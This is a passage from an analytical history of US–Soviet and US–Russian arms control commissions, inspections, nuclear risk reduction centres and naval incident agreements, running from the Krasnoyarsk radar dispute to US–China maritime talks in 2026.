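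A third explanation is that the American administration preferred public charges to private settlement. Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, argues that the administration heavily downplayed the SCC in Reagan's first term. The Los Angeles Times' *Arms Treaty Foes Distort Soviet Record*, an opinion piece by a former employee of the arms control agency, claimed that Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger had ordered Ellis to use the commission only for accusations. The writer was plainly hostile to the administration, but he quoted Weinberger, who in 1985 called the SCC process "a diplomatic carpet under which Soviet violations have been continuously swept". Perle similarly told the Los Angeles Times that the SCC was a technical forum for ambiguities, whereas "the problem is violations". The 1988 instructions also fit the claim.

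Ellis took the radar to the SCC before Reagan reported it to Congress, and he got a false answer. There was little to clarify, because everyone could see where the radar stood. A more patient commissioner might have made progress on encryption, where the rule was ambiguous.

The fourth explanation is the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the programme to develop a nationwide missile defence. Reagan announced it in March 1983, four months before the satellite found the radar. *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000) describes how SDI came to dominate the debate over the treaty. The Soviets opposed the programme, and Podvig and Woolf write that the radar gave the administration an argument against its critics.

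SDI also set off a dispute about what the treaty allowed. Article V banned the development and testing of ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. The administration came to favour a "broad reading", under which this ban did not cover systems based on new physical principles, such as lasers. The 1988 instructions say that countries could develop and test such systems wherever they were based, but could not deploy them. Under the narrower reading, the Article V ban covered these systems too. The Soviets wanted to restrict SDI research to the laboratory, which Reagan said would make the treaty stricter than its text. The SCC was supposed to discuss limits on systems based on new physical principles, but the American delegation had orders to refer questions about future SDI plans to separate talks on defence and space.

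SDI helps to explain why the case took so long to settle, though not the violation itself, since the Soviets had chosen the site years before SDI began. By 1987 Soviet officials were prepared to give up the radar in return for an American promise to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years. The Reagan administration hoped to build a missile defence, so it had good reason not to accept that restriction in exchange for the removal of a radar it already considered illegal.

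### What had changed by 1989

Between 1983 and 1989 the radar became a greater political liability for the Soviet leadership, although its location, the treaty and the commission's powers had not changed. Gorbachev wanted START, and American officials had reportedly warned that the Senate would be unlikely to approve it while Krasnoyarsk was unresolved. The INF Treaty had not been tied to the radar in this way, and the two countries signed it in December 1987 with the radar still standing. Shevardnadze told parliament that dismantling the radar would save the ABM Treaty and open the way to START.

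The commission made a modest contribution. Podvig and Woolf credit the formal process with giving both sides a common understanding of the complaint, even though the two sides disagreed about whether there was a violation. In Geneva the Soviets had committed themselves to a specific claim about space tracking, which American engineers could challenge and Soviet representatives eventually could not defend. This probably made the admission harder to avoid. But foreign ministers and presidents settled the matter, and without Gorbachev's interest in START the Soviet commissioner could have gone on repeating the claim.

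### Proposals for repair

American officials speaking to the Los Angeles Times in March 1985 suggested very different remedies. Some wanted to scrap the SCC. Pentagon officials favoured "offsetting violations", in which the United States would break a treaty to cancel out what the Soviets had gained by breaking it. The arms control agency wanted the Soviets to clear up old charges before the United States signed new agreements. Lieutenant General John Chain of the State Department wanted clearer treaty language, and John Tower, who was about to lead the talks on long-range weapons, wanted "some intrusive forms" of verification.

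People who had worked with the commission wanted to improve it. *Improving the Utility and Effectiveness of the Standing Consultative Commission* (Graybeal and Krepon, 1988) started from its failure to resolve the recent disputes satisfactorily. The *Bulletin* article had already observed that the two governments had never used the commission's power to negotiate amendments. A 1987 bill to give Congress a closer view of arms control negotiations would have partly addressed Senator Glenn's earlier complaint about oversight.

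Tower and Chain largely got what they wanted. The INF Treaty brought in on-site inspections and detailed data exchanges, and Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to Reagan, told the Senate that he thought it verifiable partly because its text was clear. The arms control agency's demand became American policy on START. The proposal to abolish consultative commissions failed, but later commissions had no more power to rule on a dispute than the SCC had.

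## Commissions backed by inspections and data exchange

Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors monitored the gate of a Soviet missile factory around the clock from July 1988, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Delegates to the treaty's commission in Geneva could base their arguments on what people from both countries had seen and measured. START I and New START also combined inspectors with a commission.

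### A commission for the inspectors' problems

Article XIII of the INF Treaty, quoted in Arms Control Law's *The U.S.-Russian INF Treaty Dispute* (2016), required the two governments to meet in the Special Verification Commission (SVC) whenever either asked, to "resolve" compliance questions and agree on measures to improve the treaty's "viability and effectiveness". The ABM Treaty had only required the parties to "consider" such questions. The stronger verb made little practical difference, since both delegations still had to agree before anything was resolved.

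The commission had a rushed start, according to an official American history of the inspections on the website of the Federation of American Scientists. The treaty entered into force on 1 June 1988 and the delegations first met on 6 June, with inspections due to begin within weeks. They agreed to provisionally use the inspection procedures that experts from both sides had drafted that spring. The American representative, Steven Steiner, and his Soviet counterpart, Mikhail Strel'tsov, signed the commission's own operating rules on 20 December. By then the two countries had carried out more than 200 inspections.

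Most of the rules were similar to the SCC's. The delegations met in Geneva, took turns presiding, formed working groups and kept their discussions confidential. But the written results were public unless both sides agreed to keep them confidential, the reverse of the SCC's rule.

The White House also brought its representative closer to policymakers than Buchheim had been at the SCC. The White House's *Special Verification Commission* (1989), a directive of 19 January, said that the American representative should take part in the interagency deliberations on compliance. It also put him on a steering group with the director of the On-Site Inspection Agency, which ran the American inspections, and the director of the American centre that exchanged treaty messages with Moscow.

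Inspectors reported problems at the factory gates to their governments, which took them to the commission, and the commission turned the answers into rules. Each week, 400 to 500 vehicles left the plant in Magna, Utah, which had made the Pershing II missile. The Americans had to send any vehicle big enough to hold a Pershing II first stage through the Soviet inspection area, where the Soviets checked the cargo with a tape measure and a fixed rod. At first they looked for anything over 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across. In December 1989 the commission reduced the length to 3.25 metres, according to the Federation of American Scientists edition of the same history.

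That change was part of a memorandum of agreement with six annexes, which Steiner and Strel'tsov signed on 21 December 1989. The memorandum covered inspection equipment, notifications, and the housing, feeding and transport of inspectors. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) reports 26 sessions of the commission and 16 amendments to the memorandum by May 2001. Some of this work resulted from the break-up of the Soviet Union. In November 1998, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *INF Implementation Agreements*, the United States signed seven agreements with Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, largely to help the five countries carry out what had been written as a bilateral treaty.

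### Thirteen years of inspections

The INF Treaty banned entire classes of missile, so even one remaining after the elimination deadline would be a violation. Inspectors did not have to check missile numbers against a limit.

Each side first declared its missiles, launchers and sites. The Soviet declaration listed 133 sites and the American one 31, including bases in allied countries. During a 90-day baseline period, inspectors compared the declarations with what they found. They then watched the other side destroy its missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American, the last by May 1991. Each side could also make 185 short-notice visits to declared sites over 13 years: 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. Each could station up to 30 inspectors permanently at one of the other's sites, the Soviets at Magna and the Americans at Votkinsk,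 in the Udmurt Republic.

Satellite monitoring remained important, and the treaty made it easier. In the treaty's first three years, the United States could ask the Soviets up to six times a year to show their road-mobile ICBMs. The Soviets then had six hours to open the shelter roofs and move the missiles and launchers outside, where they stayed in view for up to six hours. In the 1970s, by contrast, the two governments had spent four years arguing about weather shelters over American silos.

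Sources disagree about how many inspections took place. The State Department's fact sheet lists 851 by the United States and 540 by the other side. In a speech five days later, printed in the International Information Programs' *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001), Steiner gave 540 for the United States and 311 for the others. His figures add up to 851, so the fact sheet probably gives the combined total as the American one. An earlier table on the Federation of American Scientists' website also supports his figures. It lists 459 American inspections by June 1994, excluding continuous monitoring, and the quotas allowed another 80 after that.

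Inspectors could visit only what the treaty covered. In March 1990 it emerged that East Germany had 24 Soviet-made SS-23s, a type the treaty banned. The Soviet government said it had transferred them before the treaty took effect. East Germany was not a party, so on this account it did not have to declare the missiles and the Soviets did not have to destroy them. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990) reported that the U.S. government was dissatisfied with the explanation.

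### A railcar at Votkinsk

The same newspaper report was mainly about a dispute at Votkinsk. The factory there had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, an ICBM that the treaty allowed. The two had similar first stages and left the factory in similar canisters and railcars. According to the history on the Federation of American Scientists website, the clearest differences were that the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and that the second stage was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25. An inspector could not see that 20-centimetre difference from outside a sealed canister.

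The United States therefore built CargoScan, a very large X-ray machine that could image a missile inside its railcar. It was not in place until February 1990, well after the rest of the monitoring equipment. The Americans declared it ready, but the Soviets raised objections about the storage of images on magnetic tape, the joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. They also worried that the machine would show more of the SS-25 than its dimensions. Meanwhile, Senator Jesse Helms and other critics of the treaty cited the delay as evidence that the treaty was unverifiable.

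On 1 March the Soviets announced that a railcar with a missile was leaving. The American site commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, had his team measure the canister by hand and then asked for a scan. The Soviets refused, and both sides agreed to put the railcar in a nearby building while their governments talked. Justin Lifflander, one of the American inspectors, recalled in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that during the wait the Soviet guards put their rifles on the floor and the two sides threw a foam football around. The factory already owed $27,000 in fines for late delivery, and its managers asked, half-jokingly, whether the Americans would help pay.

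On 9 March the Soviets said the railcar would leave without a scan. Peterson declared that they had denied the United States its treaty rights and had the scene photographed. He also used the right under the treaty's inspection protocol to have the canister opened. The inspectors shone torches along the missile and saw three stages, so it appeared to be an SS-25. Two more missiles then left after only manual checks. Secretary of State Baker protested to Shevardnadze.

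According to the account on the Federation of American Scientists website, each government then sent a small team to Votkinsk. George Look, the Pentagon's representative on the SVC, led the American team. In five days the teams agreed on technical and operating changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what the treaty documents allowed CargoScan to do. By the end of March the machine was scanning outgoing railcars.

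Lifflander writes that the Americans called the incident an "ambiguity" and not a violation, even though Peterson had formally recorded a denial of rights. The softer word was accurate as far as the missile was concerned, because opening the canister had already settled the main question. The remaining question was how to run a machine, and the people who knew the answer were standing next to it. That problem was also much easier to fix than a radar the size of the one at Krasnoyarsk.

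### Deadlines for an urgent complaint

START I limited weapons that both countries meant to keep, so inspectors had to check numbers that changed as missiles moved, aged and went in for repair, and the two countries had to keep each other informed through regular data exchanges and notifications. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* gives a figure of 28 short-notice inspections a year under START I, of four types.

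Its commission, the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission (JCIC), had much firmer rules on timing than the SCC, set out in the *Protocol on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission* (Federation of American Scientists). A government that received a request for an ordinary session had to answer within 14 days, and the session had to open no more than 30 days after the date in the request. Either side could call a special session for an "urgent concern" about compliance.

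Suppose that on 1 March the United States had asked for a special session on 15 March. Russia would have had until 8 March to accept or to propose another date no later than 25 March. The session could last at most 30 days, so it would have ended by late April. The United States could also have proposed a "visit with special right of access" to the place that concerned it, and if Russia had agreed, the two could have skipped the session.

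A visit of this kind might have helped in a case like Krasnoyarsk, but the other side could still refuse it. The deadlines applied only to answering and meeting, so a government could comply with all of them without conceding anything.

The protocol also let the commission change its technical provisions without a treaty amendment if the change did not affect "substantive rights or obligations". Graybeal had made much the same distinction in 1979. The State Department's *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (2010) gives examples of how the JCIC used this power. The JCIC agreed on extra ways to confirm the dimensions of the first stages of submarine-launched missiles, on notices about rescheduled activities, and on allowing diplomats to meet inspectors at the airport.

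After 1991 the commission had five members. Once the United States and at least one other party had signed an agreement, the rest had 30 days to accept it or object. In most cases a party that did neither was bound by it. Because the parties had agreed in advance what silence would mean, it no longer posed the danger Graybeal had seen. A diplomatic cable in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2009) contains the commission's fifty-sixth agreement, which American and Russian representatives signed in October 2009, weeks before START I expired, to wind up the continuous monitoring at Votkinsk.

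### The missile with a red box

The JCIC's most creative decision concerned the RS-24, a Russian ICBM. START I prohibited a party from increasing the number of warheads on an existing type of missile, and it required a new type to differ substantially from the old ones so that a party could not evade the rule by renaming a missile. In 2007 Russia tested its single-warhead Topol-M with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. Podvig and Woolf write that this would normally count as a violation, and arguably a militarily significant one, since it let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads it could not otherwise have kept on ICBMs.

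The United States apparently made a political decision not to pursue the matter. Inspectors still needed an "observable difference" between two essentially identical missiles. The commission agreed that Russia would mark the RS-24's launcher with paint or something similar and attach a red box to the front of its canister.

Podvig and Woolf treat this as a success because the parties used the treaty's flexibility to avoid a damaging dispute. That reading is generous, because the rule was meant to stop Russia from putting more warheads on an old design. The box let inspectors identify the missile, but the commission had in effect agreed that the rule would not prevent the extra warheads. The case shows that a commission with detailed procedures can carry out almost any bargain the two governments want, including one that sets aside part of the treaty.

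### New START and the converted launchers

New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC) had to meet at least twice a year unless both sides agreed otherwise. According to the State Department, it could resolve compliance questions, make technical changes to the protocol and consider whether the treaty applied to a new kind of weapon. Each year it discussed the exchange of telemetry, which the two countries had argued about in the 1980s. The governments could negotiate a treaty amendment in the commission, but the U.S. Senate would have to approve it.

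| | SVC (INF) | JCIC (START I) | BCC (New START) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | When either side asks | When either side asks; reply due in 14 days | At least two a year unless both agree otherwise |
| Power over procedures | Measures to improve the treaty's "viability and effectiveness" | The same, and protocol changes that leave substantive rights alone | As for the JCIC |
| Secrecy | Discussions confidential, written results public by default | The same | The same |
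| Short-notice inspections a year, per side | 20, then 15, then 10 | 28 | 18 |

Less was lost than the fall from 28 inspections to 18 suggests. The Union of Concerned Scientists points out that each of the ten "Type One" inspections combined two kinds of START I visit. Inspectors checked the declared data for a base and also looked at the front end of a missile to count its warheads, which nobody could do from outside a silo in the 1970s.

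The State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* of 2012 reports that both countries used all 18 of their inspections in 2011 and had already exchanged more than 2,300 notifications. At that rate, each side could have made 162 inspections in the treaty's first nine years. The commission kept refining the procedures. One agreement, published by the Department of Defense, required a country that handed over telemetry to demonstrate how to play it back and explain how it had encoded the data. Any remaining questions went to the commission.

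The longest-running dispute was about American conversions. Under the conversion procedures in Part Three of the protocol, a country could remove a launcher or bomber from the count without destroying it (Department of Defense). The United States converted some launch tubes on its missile submarines and some B-52H bombers so that they could no longer be used for nuclear weapons. In February 2018 both countries announced that they had met the treaty's limits (Arms Control Association, *New START at a Glance*), but Russia added that it could not confirm that the American conversions were irreversible. The United States said that it had followed the procedures.

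Inspectors could see what workers had removed or blocked in a converted tube, but not how long it would take to reverse the work, which was what worried Russia. The SCC's 1974 standard, that reviving a dismantled launcher should not be substantially quicker than building a new one, does not work well here because a converted tube sits in a submarine that is still in service, next to tubes that still hold missiles. Russia's question was reasonable, although Russia also had an interest in keeping a complaint it could use later. It was still complaining about the conversions when it suspended the treaty in 2023.

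### A cruise missile without a name

The INF inspections ended in May 2001, and the Special Verification Commission soon had little to do. It had met 26 times in the thirteen years of inspections. Judging by the session numbers in *INF Special Verification Commission Session Held This Week* (Tabirian, 2016), it met three more times by 2003 and then not at all for thirteen years.

During that gap, the United States concluded that Russia had tested a ground-launched cruise missile at a prohibited range. According to Podvig and Woolf, American diplomats raised the matter with Russia in 2013, and in 2014 President Barack Obama wrote to President Vladimir Putin and the State Department published the charge. Russia denied it and asked for evidence. The Americans said they had given Russia enough information to identify the missile, but they did not formally name it. Either government could have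 called a meeting of the SVC at any time, but neither did until the United States called one in the autumn of 2016. The commission met in Geneva that November.

The commission met again in December 2017. By then the Trump administration had named the missile as the 9M729, but it did not publicly describe the alleged violation until November 2018. The Americans agreed that Russia had never tested the 9M729 from its mobile launcher to a range beyond 500 kilometres, but they believed Russia had first tested it to a longer range from a fixed launcher. The treaty allowed such tests for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, but a missile tested this way could not then go on a mobile launcher on land. Russia apparently replied that the missile on the fixed launcher was a different one.

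The dispute was therefore about whether two missiles were the same. Inspectors at Votkinsk had answered that kind of question every week with a tape measure and later an X-ray, but in 2017 there were no inspectors. The American evidence came from intelligence, which Washington shared with some NATO allies but not with Russia. Podvig and Woolf think the evidence was convincing, but because Russia never saw it, the two sides never had an agreed set of facts to argue about, unlike in the Krasnoyarsk dispute. Reviving the old inspections might not have been enough, since the negotiators had designed them for the missiles of the 1980s and had defined a cruise missile's range rather vaguely.

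Politics made a settlement even less likely. The Obama administration would not discuss a remedy until Russia admitted to a violation, even an inadvertent one. Russia had its own complaints about American target missiles, armed drones and land-based missile defence launchers that it said could also fire cruise missiles. Some of these complaints dated from 2000 and 2001, so Russia had not simply invented them in reply. By then, neither government was strongly committed to the treaty. The United States declared a material breach in December 2018, gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019 and left six months later.

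### How New START stopped working

Inspections were the first part of New START to stop. The United States and Russia suspended them in spring 2020 because of the pandemic, while data exchanges and notifications continued. In February 2021 the two countries extended the treaty by five years but did not manage to restart inspections.

In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia announced that it was temporarily withdrawing its sites from inspection. It said that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from reaching the United States on equal terms. The BCC existed to solve practical problems like this, and the two sides arranged a session in Cairo for the end of November. Russia postponed the session at the last moment and did not offer a new date. Russian officials linked the postponement to American support for Ukraine.

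In January 2023 the State Department told Congress that Russia was violating the treaty by refusing inspections and refusing to meet in the commission. It had not found that Russia exceeded the warhead limit, but said it could be less sure without inspections. On 21 February Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to stay within the limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and began to withhold its own information. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Treaty* dates the main American countermeasures to June 2023, when Washington stopped sending most of its notifications.

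From then on, the two countries monitored each other's long-range forces mostly by national technical means, as they had in 1972. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the treaty's limits for another year after it expired if the United States did the same. The offer did not bring back the inspectors or the commission. The Arms Control Association reported in April 2026 that the United States had given no formal response, and by then the treaty had expired.

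### The position in late 2026

In November 2026 there was no successor treaty, and formal negotiations had not begun. President Donald Trump wanted "a new, improved and modernized" agreement that included China. According to Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*, China has a little over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000. China has little reason to accept a ceiling near its present number, and the United States and Russia would be very unlikely to let it build up to theirs.

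On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen, the first meeting of its kind between the three countries' leaders. In a joint declaration, they repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* noted that the declaration set no deadline, named no format for talks and did not commit anyone to a treaty. KBC's *China, US, and Russia agree on four-point framework for global stability* lists its other main subjects as United Nations reform, energy supplies and the legal immunity of officials.

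Xi also called at the summit for regular high-level exchanges and for mechanisms for crisis communication and prevention, the Global Times (2026) reported. Such mechanisms might reduce the risk of misunderstanding, but none of the three would learn from them how many missiles the others had. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association thought the summit could at best start a process that leads to sustained negotiations. The promise of dialogue fails all four tests of a verifiable commitment, since it defines no item, requires nothing whose absence another party could detect, sets no date and names no forum for raising doubts.

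### Why a government can refuse to meet

Inspection made the commissions better at the work they already did. It gave both delegations evidence they could discuss openly. The SCC had rarely had such evidence, because Graybeal always had to protect the satellites and sensors behind his complaints. Inspection also gave the delegations a steady supply of small problems that experts could solve. It did not make either government more willing to give up something it wanted, as the cases of the RS-24 and 9M729 missiles showed in different ways.

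Backing commissions with inspections and data exchange also gave each side more cooperation to suspend. A government can refuse a session without adding warheads, and it can change its mind within a week. Exceeding a limit is slower, more expensive and more alarming. A government that wants to show its anger about something else, as Russia did about Ukraine, will therefore probably start by suspending inspections and commission meetings. The United States had treated meetings as optional earlier, when the Reagan administration turned down an SCC session in 1988.

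Better rules would have helped only a little. New START required two commission sessions a year, so Russia's refusal to meet was a clear breach, and the United States could say so. But the commission was the place to raise a breach, and Russia was refusing to attend. If a permanent staff had done some of the work without needing both governments' delegations present, it would have been harder to stop everything at once.

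Russia does not seem to have gained much from refusing to meet in the BCC. The refusal did not end American support for Ukraine, and the United States responded by stopping its own notifications. But the United States probably lost more information than Russia did, because so much about American forces is public. Graybeal had once referred the Soviets to county records, and American officials had no similar source in Russia.

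## Message centres and naval consultations on dangerous incidents

By the summer of 2023, Russia and the United States had stopped inspecting each other's missile bases and exchanging most New START data, but duty officers at the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow still tested the line between them every two hours. The centers deal with events such as missile launches. The United States has also held regular talks between officers about dangerous encounters at sea, first with the Soviet Union and later with China.

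### Two centres and a leaders' hotline

The hotline of June 1963 was the first direct link between the White House and the Kremlin. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the Cuban missile crisis and the standoff over Berlin. It is reserved for heads of government.

In the early 1980s, a working group led by Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner wanted a channel for officials too. It proposed centres that would watch around the clock for events that could lead to a nuclear incident, stay in contact if terrorists obtained a weapon, and host talks on nuclear doctrine. Two events in 1983 strengthened the group's case. On 1 September the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner, and on 26 September their warning system falsely reported five American missiles. A Soviet colonel, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to escalate the alert.

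The centres the two governments agreed on in September 1987 did much less. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet* explains that they have no crisis management role and mainly pass on notifications required by other agreements. Some American commentators suspected the Reagan administration of shrinking the plan to keep Congress out of the negotiations. But Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, cite CIA reports that the Americans had suggested wider uses and the Soviets had insisted on nuclear matters only.

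The first list of notifications covered only missile launches, with one entry under the 1971 accidents agreement and one under the 1972 naval agreement. Either side could also send other messages as a "display of good will".

The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the Defence Ministry. Their representatives meet at least once a year to discuss how the system is working. The centres at first communicated by fax over satellite links. Encryption devices mixed each message with random data from floppy disks, and each embassy delivered the keys to the other side.

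### One launch notice, step by step

Suppose the United States plans to test an ICBM. The responsible agency drafts a notice and sends it to the American centre, usually electronically. The two countries have agreed on the layout and standard wording, so the drafter mostly fills in the details. A watch officer proofreads the draft and checks that it complies with the agreement, and other staff review it. The centre then transmits the notice in English within the required time, and the Russian centre translates it.

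When a Russian notice arrives, the American watch officer translates it. If it is urgent, the officer first telephones the military and intelligence agencies that need it, then sends them the English text over government networks. According to the U.S. State Department's *NRRC Watch Center*, the staff work three eight-hour shifts, and an officer qualified in Russian must always be on duty. The fixed formats let a computer translate some messages. They also save time before transmission because, as Gottemoeller and Zhukov point out, governments have in effect authorised these messages in advance.

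A launch notice can go undelivered within the government that receives it, as happened in 1995. Norway told the Russian Foreign Ministry that its scientists would launch a research rocket, but the notice never reached the officers who ran Russia's early warning system. After the system detected the rocket, President Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases used to order a nuclear strike. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the Russian centre would have got the notice to the right people. That is plausible, since the centre belongs to the Defence Ministry, but nobody has established where the Norwegian notice was lost.

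### What the traffic amounted to

The centres began work on 1 April 1988 and had exchanged 1,800 messages by the end of that year, almost all under the INF Treaty, according to the U.S. State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012). The American centre later began handling messages for other agreements and now communicates with more than 50 countries.

| Notifications at the American centre | 2017 | 2019 | 2022 |
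|---|---|---|---|
| New START, received | 1,035 | 854 | 891 |
| New START, sent | 1,172 | 1,514 | 1,182 |
| Vienna Document, received | 1,608 | 1,885 | 1,561 |

The centre's director gave these figures to Gottemoeller and Zhukov. In each of these years, the centre received more messages under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on exchanging military information, than under New START. Tests of the Russian line are even more frequent. At one every two hours, they total 4,380 a year, about twice the number of New START messages sent and received in 2022.

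After Russia suspended New START, officials told TIME they expected Russian notifications to fall below 10 percent of the 2019 level. Apart from test and service messages, only occasional launch notices still arrived, under a separate 1988 agreement. Alberque and colleagues reported in May 2026 that the two countries were still exchanging these notices. The centres survived the dispute but could not make either government share information about its forces.

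The centres could still carry an unplanned message, as they had on 11 September 2001. The attack on the Pentagon had cut the military's link with Moscow while American forces were moving to DEFCON 3, the middle of five alert levels. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage used the American centre to tell the Russians about the alert and assure them that it was "not directed at Russia". This removed an obvious source of confusion, though nobody knows how Moscow would have reacted without the message. Putin was also the first foreign leader to telephone President Bush that day.

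Gottemoeller, a former under secretary of state, and Zhukov argue that the centres have reduced the risk of miscalculation, but concede that there is little public evidence that the centres prevented an escalation. The traffic figures show that the system works reliably, but its effect on risk depends on who reads the messages and how they react.

### Rules for ships that get too close

In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped each other and aircraft flew low over them. Soviet crews shone lights at ships' bridges to blind the people steering. In May 1968 a Soviet Tu-16 bomber crashed while flying dangerously low over the aircraft carrier USS *Essex* off Norway.

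In November 1970, Moscow accepted Washington's proposal for talks. Smith writes in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that the naval staffs then needed only two sessions of nine days each, which he attributes to their practical approach and the lack of political attention. Navy Secretary Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on 25 May 1972, a day before the SALT I agreements were signed.

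Under the rules, as summarised by the Federation of American Scientists, crews must:

- avoid collisions and stay out of the other side's formations
- keep surveillance ships at a safe distance
- signal their movements when they are close
- refrain from simulated attacks and from lighting up the other side's bridges
- warn ships when submarines are exercising nearby

Under the agreement, pilots must take great care when approaching ships or aircraft and may not perform aerobatics over ships. The agreement does not define a "safe distance" in metres. Graybeal's objection would have applied to a fixed number, since captains could have sailed right up to the limit.

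If a captain reports a breach, his navy raises it through the naval attachés at the two embassies. The two navies then review the year's incidents at an annual meeting. Vice Admiral Weinel, who led the American side at the first one in May 1973, told his delegation not to posture or try to learn secrets, and to accept that the Russians might be right. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) recounts that when an airline lost the Soviet delegation's luggage, Weinel joked that the Americans had not finished searching it. His counterpart, Admiral Alekseyev, afterwards told people how honest Weinel was. The meeting led to a protocol that extended the ban on simulated attacks to merchant ships.

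### Complaints during the crises of 1980 and 1983

In April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States sent the USS *Harlan County* to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. Between 11 and 18 April, its crew counted six breaches of the agreement, and two more incidents followed. The head of the US Navy, Admiral Thomas Hayward, considered postponing the annual meeting planned for Moscow on 12 May.

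Civilian officials in the Pentagon had already considered delaying the meeting or moving it to a neutral city such as Vienna, but they did not approve a postponement. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued that the Soviets might call a postponement a breach and demand a new negotiation, and that the meeting existed to deal with violations like these. The delegation went to Moscow but skipped the usual sightseeing. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, adds that the Soviet officers were annoyed and kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

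After the Soviets shot down the Korean airliner in 1983, their ships interfered with American and Japanese recovery work in the Sea of Japan. The United States protested through the agreement's channel, and the harassment stopped. At the 1984 review, Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth found the Soviets open about what they had done and eager to save the agreement. Captain Edward Melanson, another American delegate, thought the Soviet navy valued the agreement partly because dealing directly with the US Navy set it apart from the other Soviet services.

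### Did the number of incidents fall?

Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Winkler also finds a substantial drop in the agreement's first decade, and Pedrozo (2012) writes that the agreement "all but eliminated" unsafe conduct for forty years. In a foreword quoted by the Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018), Warner credited the agreement with greatly reducing the number of incidents, but he had led the American negotiators.

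None of them gives comparable yearly counts from before and after 1972. According to a review of Winkler's book, the Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*, he lists over 300 reportable incidents since 1972 between American forces and the Soviet, Russian or Chinese navies. The book covers the period to 2016, so the average is about seven a year. That is too many to be consistent with Pedrozo's claim unless most were minor.

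Even a clear fall in incidents would not prove that the agreement caused it. Relations improved in the early 1970s, both navies were gaining experience of operating close together, and other countries also adopted better rules for avoiding collisions. Individual cases are stronger evidence, because one side objected to a specific practice and the other changed it. Lehman said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at the annual meeting, "those practices stopped". He also said that after Soviet complaints, the US Navy had changed how its aircraft joined up with Soviet bombers.

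The agreement did not stop every dangerous approach. In April 2016, Russian attack aircraft made low, close passes over the destroyer USS *Donald Cook* in the Baltic. The Department of Defense reported that the two navies skipped their 2020 meeting because of the pandemic but later held another. The agreement was still in force on its fiftieth anniversary in May 2022, three months into Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine.

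### Consultation without rules of conduct

American and Chinese defence ministers signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in Beijing on 19 January 1998. It set up talks about safety at sea but, unlike the 1972 agreement, set no rules for captains or pilots. "The World and Japan" Database's *Agreement Between the Department of Defense of the United States of America* (1998) provides for an annual meeting of two or three days, led by an admiral or general from each side, and for working groups of specialists. Both sides must agree to the agenda and to any special meeting. The discussions are confidential, although the two sides can publish an agreed summary.

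According to the text in "The World and Japan" Database, a government that cannot take part in a meeting only has to say so in writing, so missing one is not necessarily a breach.

The United States and China later added written rules for encounters in the air and at sea. Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* notes that these rules are voluntary and mostly say what crews "should" do, whereas the American-Soviet rules were binding. It dismisses the 1998 agreement as one "to talk about talking".

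Copying the Soviet agreement might not help much with China. UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* argues that international collision rules already cover the problem and that a Cold War agreement would be the wrong model for relations with China. It also points out that the Soviet navy operated worldwide. Soviet and American crews therefore faced similar risks from each other, whereas many disputed encounters with China happen near the Chinese coast.

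### Suspended in 2022, meeting again by 2024

In August 2022, China suspended the maritime talks and several other exchanges after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. CNN (2024) reported that the working group next met in Honolulu on 3 and 4 April 2024, with 18 officials on each side. The Washington Times (2024) dates the previous meeting to December 2021, so the two sides had gone 28 months without one, including about 20 months under the suspension.

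The Pentagon said in October 2023 that it had logged about 300 risky incidents with Chinese forces since September 2021. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that, in April 2024, a senior American military official said unsafe encounters had fallen in recent months. He would not say why, but said American behaviour had not changed. The talks cannot have caused the fall, which began before they resumed, although Chinese leaders may have wanted both calmer encounters and renewed talks.

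The talks have since survived at least one smaller dispute. The two sides held their annual meeting from 6 to 8 November 2024, according to Nghien cuu Bien Dong. Later that month China refused a meeting of defence ministers because of American arms sales to Taiwan, but the maritime talks continued in 2025 and 2026.

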